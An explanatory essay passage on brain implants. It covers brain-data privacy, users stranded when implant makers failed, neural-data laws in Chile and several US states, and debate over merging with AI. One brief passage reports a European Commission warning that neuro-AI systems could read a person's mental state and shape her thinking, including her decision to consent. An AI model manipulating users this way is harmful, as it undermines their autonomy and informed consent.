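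The Indian case shows that inaccurate mind-reading can be as dangerous as the accurate kind, because a judge who believes that a brain signal reveals guilt can convict the defendant whether or not it does.

The law professor Daniel Solove thinks special protection for brain data is necessary but far from sufficient. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), he argues that AI can infer a great deal about mental life from other kinds of data. At present, a person's search history probably reveals more about her than a brain-sensing headband does. But an implant that decodes inner speech could pick up words she had decided not to type.

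### When the maker stops supporting it

Second Sight, a Californian company, made a retinal implant called the Argus II that gave blind people a crude form of vision, mostly flashes and edges of light. More than 350 people worldwide received its implants. The company stopped making the Argus II in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt in 2020, when it laid off most of its staff.

The journalists Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in 2022 that one user's external processor had broken and the company couldn't repair it. He got a replacement only by asking around among doctors and other patients. Another user needed a brain scan for possible tumours, but the company didn't give him the information his doctors needed to do an MRI safely, so he had a less detailed CT scan instead. Removing an implant that no longer works requires another operation.

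Leggett had to have her implant taken out after NeuroVista, the company that made it, ran out of money, although she and her husband tried to buy the device. She told researchers she had lost part of herself.

A healthy user who lost her implant could be worse off than before she got it, even though she would only return to her normal abilities. She might have taken a job, or agreed to a mortgage, that she could manage only with the implant. Her normal abilities would also no longer be good enough if her colleagues still had their implants.

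Much of the danger of losing support for an implant is avoidable. Governments could require implant makers to set aside money for long-term support before anyone receives an implant, as many require mining companies to do for cleanup. They could also require makers to deposit their software and designs with a third party, which would release them if the company failed. Neither measure would help much if the implant's main function depended on an AI model that someone had to keep running.

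### What the law covers

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American headset company, to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment. In the United States, Colorado passed the first state law protecting brain data in 2024, and California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont followed, according to Pluribus News. Delaware did the same in September 2026 (Delaware Governor's Office, *Legislative Advisories #57*, 2026).

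| Measure | What it does | An important gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, 2021 | Protects brain activity in the constitution | Leaves the details to other laws |
| Colorado, 2024 | Treats neural data as sensitive | Covers only data used to identify people |
| California, 2024 | Lets people limit how companies use it | Excludes inferences from other data |
| UNESCO, 2025 | Sets standards for 194 countries | Not legally binding |
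| Vermont, 2026 | Recognises six neurological rights | Has no detailed rules or penalties |
| Delaware, 2026 | Requires consent before use, from January 2027 | Covers data, not stimulation |

Much of what these laws achieve depends on their definitions. According to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026), California covers signals from the whole nervous system. Connecticut covers only the brain and spinal cord, so its law excludes a wristband that reads nerves and muscles in the arm. Solove considers such definitions too narrow. Delaware has moved partway towards his view by also protecting inferences from other data that reveal a sensitive category, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*.

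Vermont came closest to addressing manipulation. Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), a 32-page bill passed by the House, defined "consciousness bypass", a term for certain ways of manipulating people with neurotechnology. The five-page act that the governor signed in May, Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), left out that definition. It still recognises a right to protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity, and gives an advisory council until January 2027 to recommend further legislation.

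The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. As Antonopoulos points out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of brain data, but only case by case, and it can't directly regulate medical devices. A Senate bill, the *MIND Act of 2025*, would order the commission to study the subject.

Most of these laws treat an implant as a source of data. *Governing neuro-AI* (2026), from the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism, takes a broader view. It warns that a system combining AI with neurotechnology could infer a person's mental state, adapt to it and shape her thinking through continuous feedback. This warning is closer to niplav's concern. Consent rules might stop a company from selling Maria's brain data, but they offer little protection against an AI that was influencing her decision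 to consent.

### Whether a successful merge would end humanity

Some critics object to merging with AI even if it goes as planned. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* accuses Altman of wanting humanity to go extinct. Altman wrote in *The Merge* that people could either "fade into an evolutionary tree branch" or work out how to merge successfully. The article argues that because an AI can't become a biological human, people would have to become digital, and would then no longer be human. It adds that immortal rulers could torture a digital person forever, and that the billionaires who control the technology would probably keep most people out.

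Transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human limits, reply that people have always changed themselves. Learning to read alters how the brain responds to what it sees, yet nobody considers literate people a different species. Sandberg sees no philosophical reason to treat brain technology as fundamentally different from older ways of changing the mind. A piano lesson, a drug and an implant might all make it easier to learn the piano. He adds that evolution selected for having many grandchildren, which is not what most people now want from life, so there is no reason to think it produced the best possible mind.

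This is a good answer to anyone who objects to implants in general, but it is less convincing for uploading, which would be a much greater change. The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but argues that radical enhancement could cut people off from the experiences and relationships they value as humans. A literate daughter can still share most of her illiterate mother's life, but if her mind ran a thousand times faster, she would find a conversation with her mother very slow.

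The word "extinction" also covers very different outcomes. If everyone alive chose to upload and survived, *Homo sapiens* would go extinct without anybody dying, though Schneider and others dispute whether people would survive uploading. A plague that killed everyone would also end the species, but it would be far worse.

Truthdig also reads too much into Altman's words when it claims that, in his view, AI and the people who had merged with it would enslave everyone who refused. The remark it relies on, "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us", comes from a 2016 interview and described a future without a merge. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects many people not to plug in.

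The article is more convincing when it asks what would happen to people who declined to merge. If merging were the only way to avoid being powerless, hardly anyone could freely refuse it. Merging would be much easier to defend if those who declined kept their rights, their income and some say over the future.

### Who would accept an implant

In November 2021 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 10,000 American adults on a brain chip that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. Only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad and the rest weren't sure. One in five would want the chip themselves and 78% would not. In a 2016 Pew survey, about a third said they would want a similar implant.

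Support for brain chips depended heavily on their purpose and on whether users could control them. About three-quarters of people in the 2021 survey favoured allowing chips that helped paralysed people to move. Nearly six in ten said chips for healthy people would be more acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off. About six in ten expected most people to feel pressure to get one if these chips became common.

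Both surveys took place before Neuralink's first human operation, and people's answers may change once they know somebody with an implant. Their answers may also depend more on what the implant would change than on how it works. Sandberg describes a study of enhancement in general in which students were happy to improve their attention and memory, but only 9% were willing to become kinder. The students were most reluctant to change the traits they considered central to who they were.
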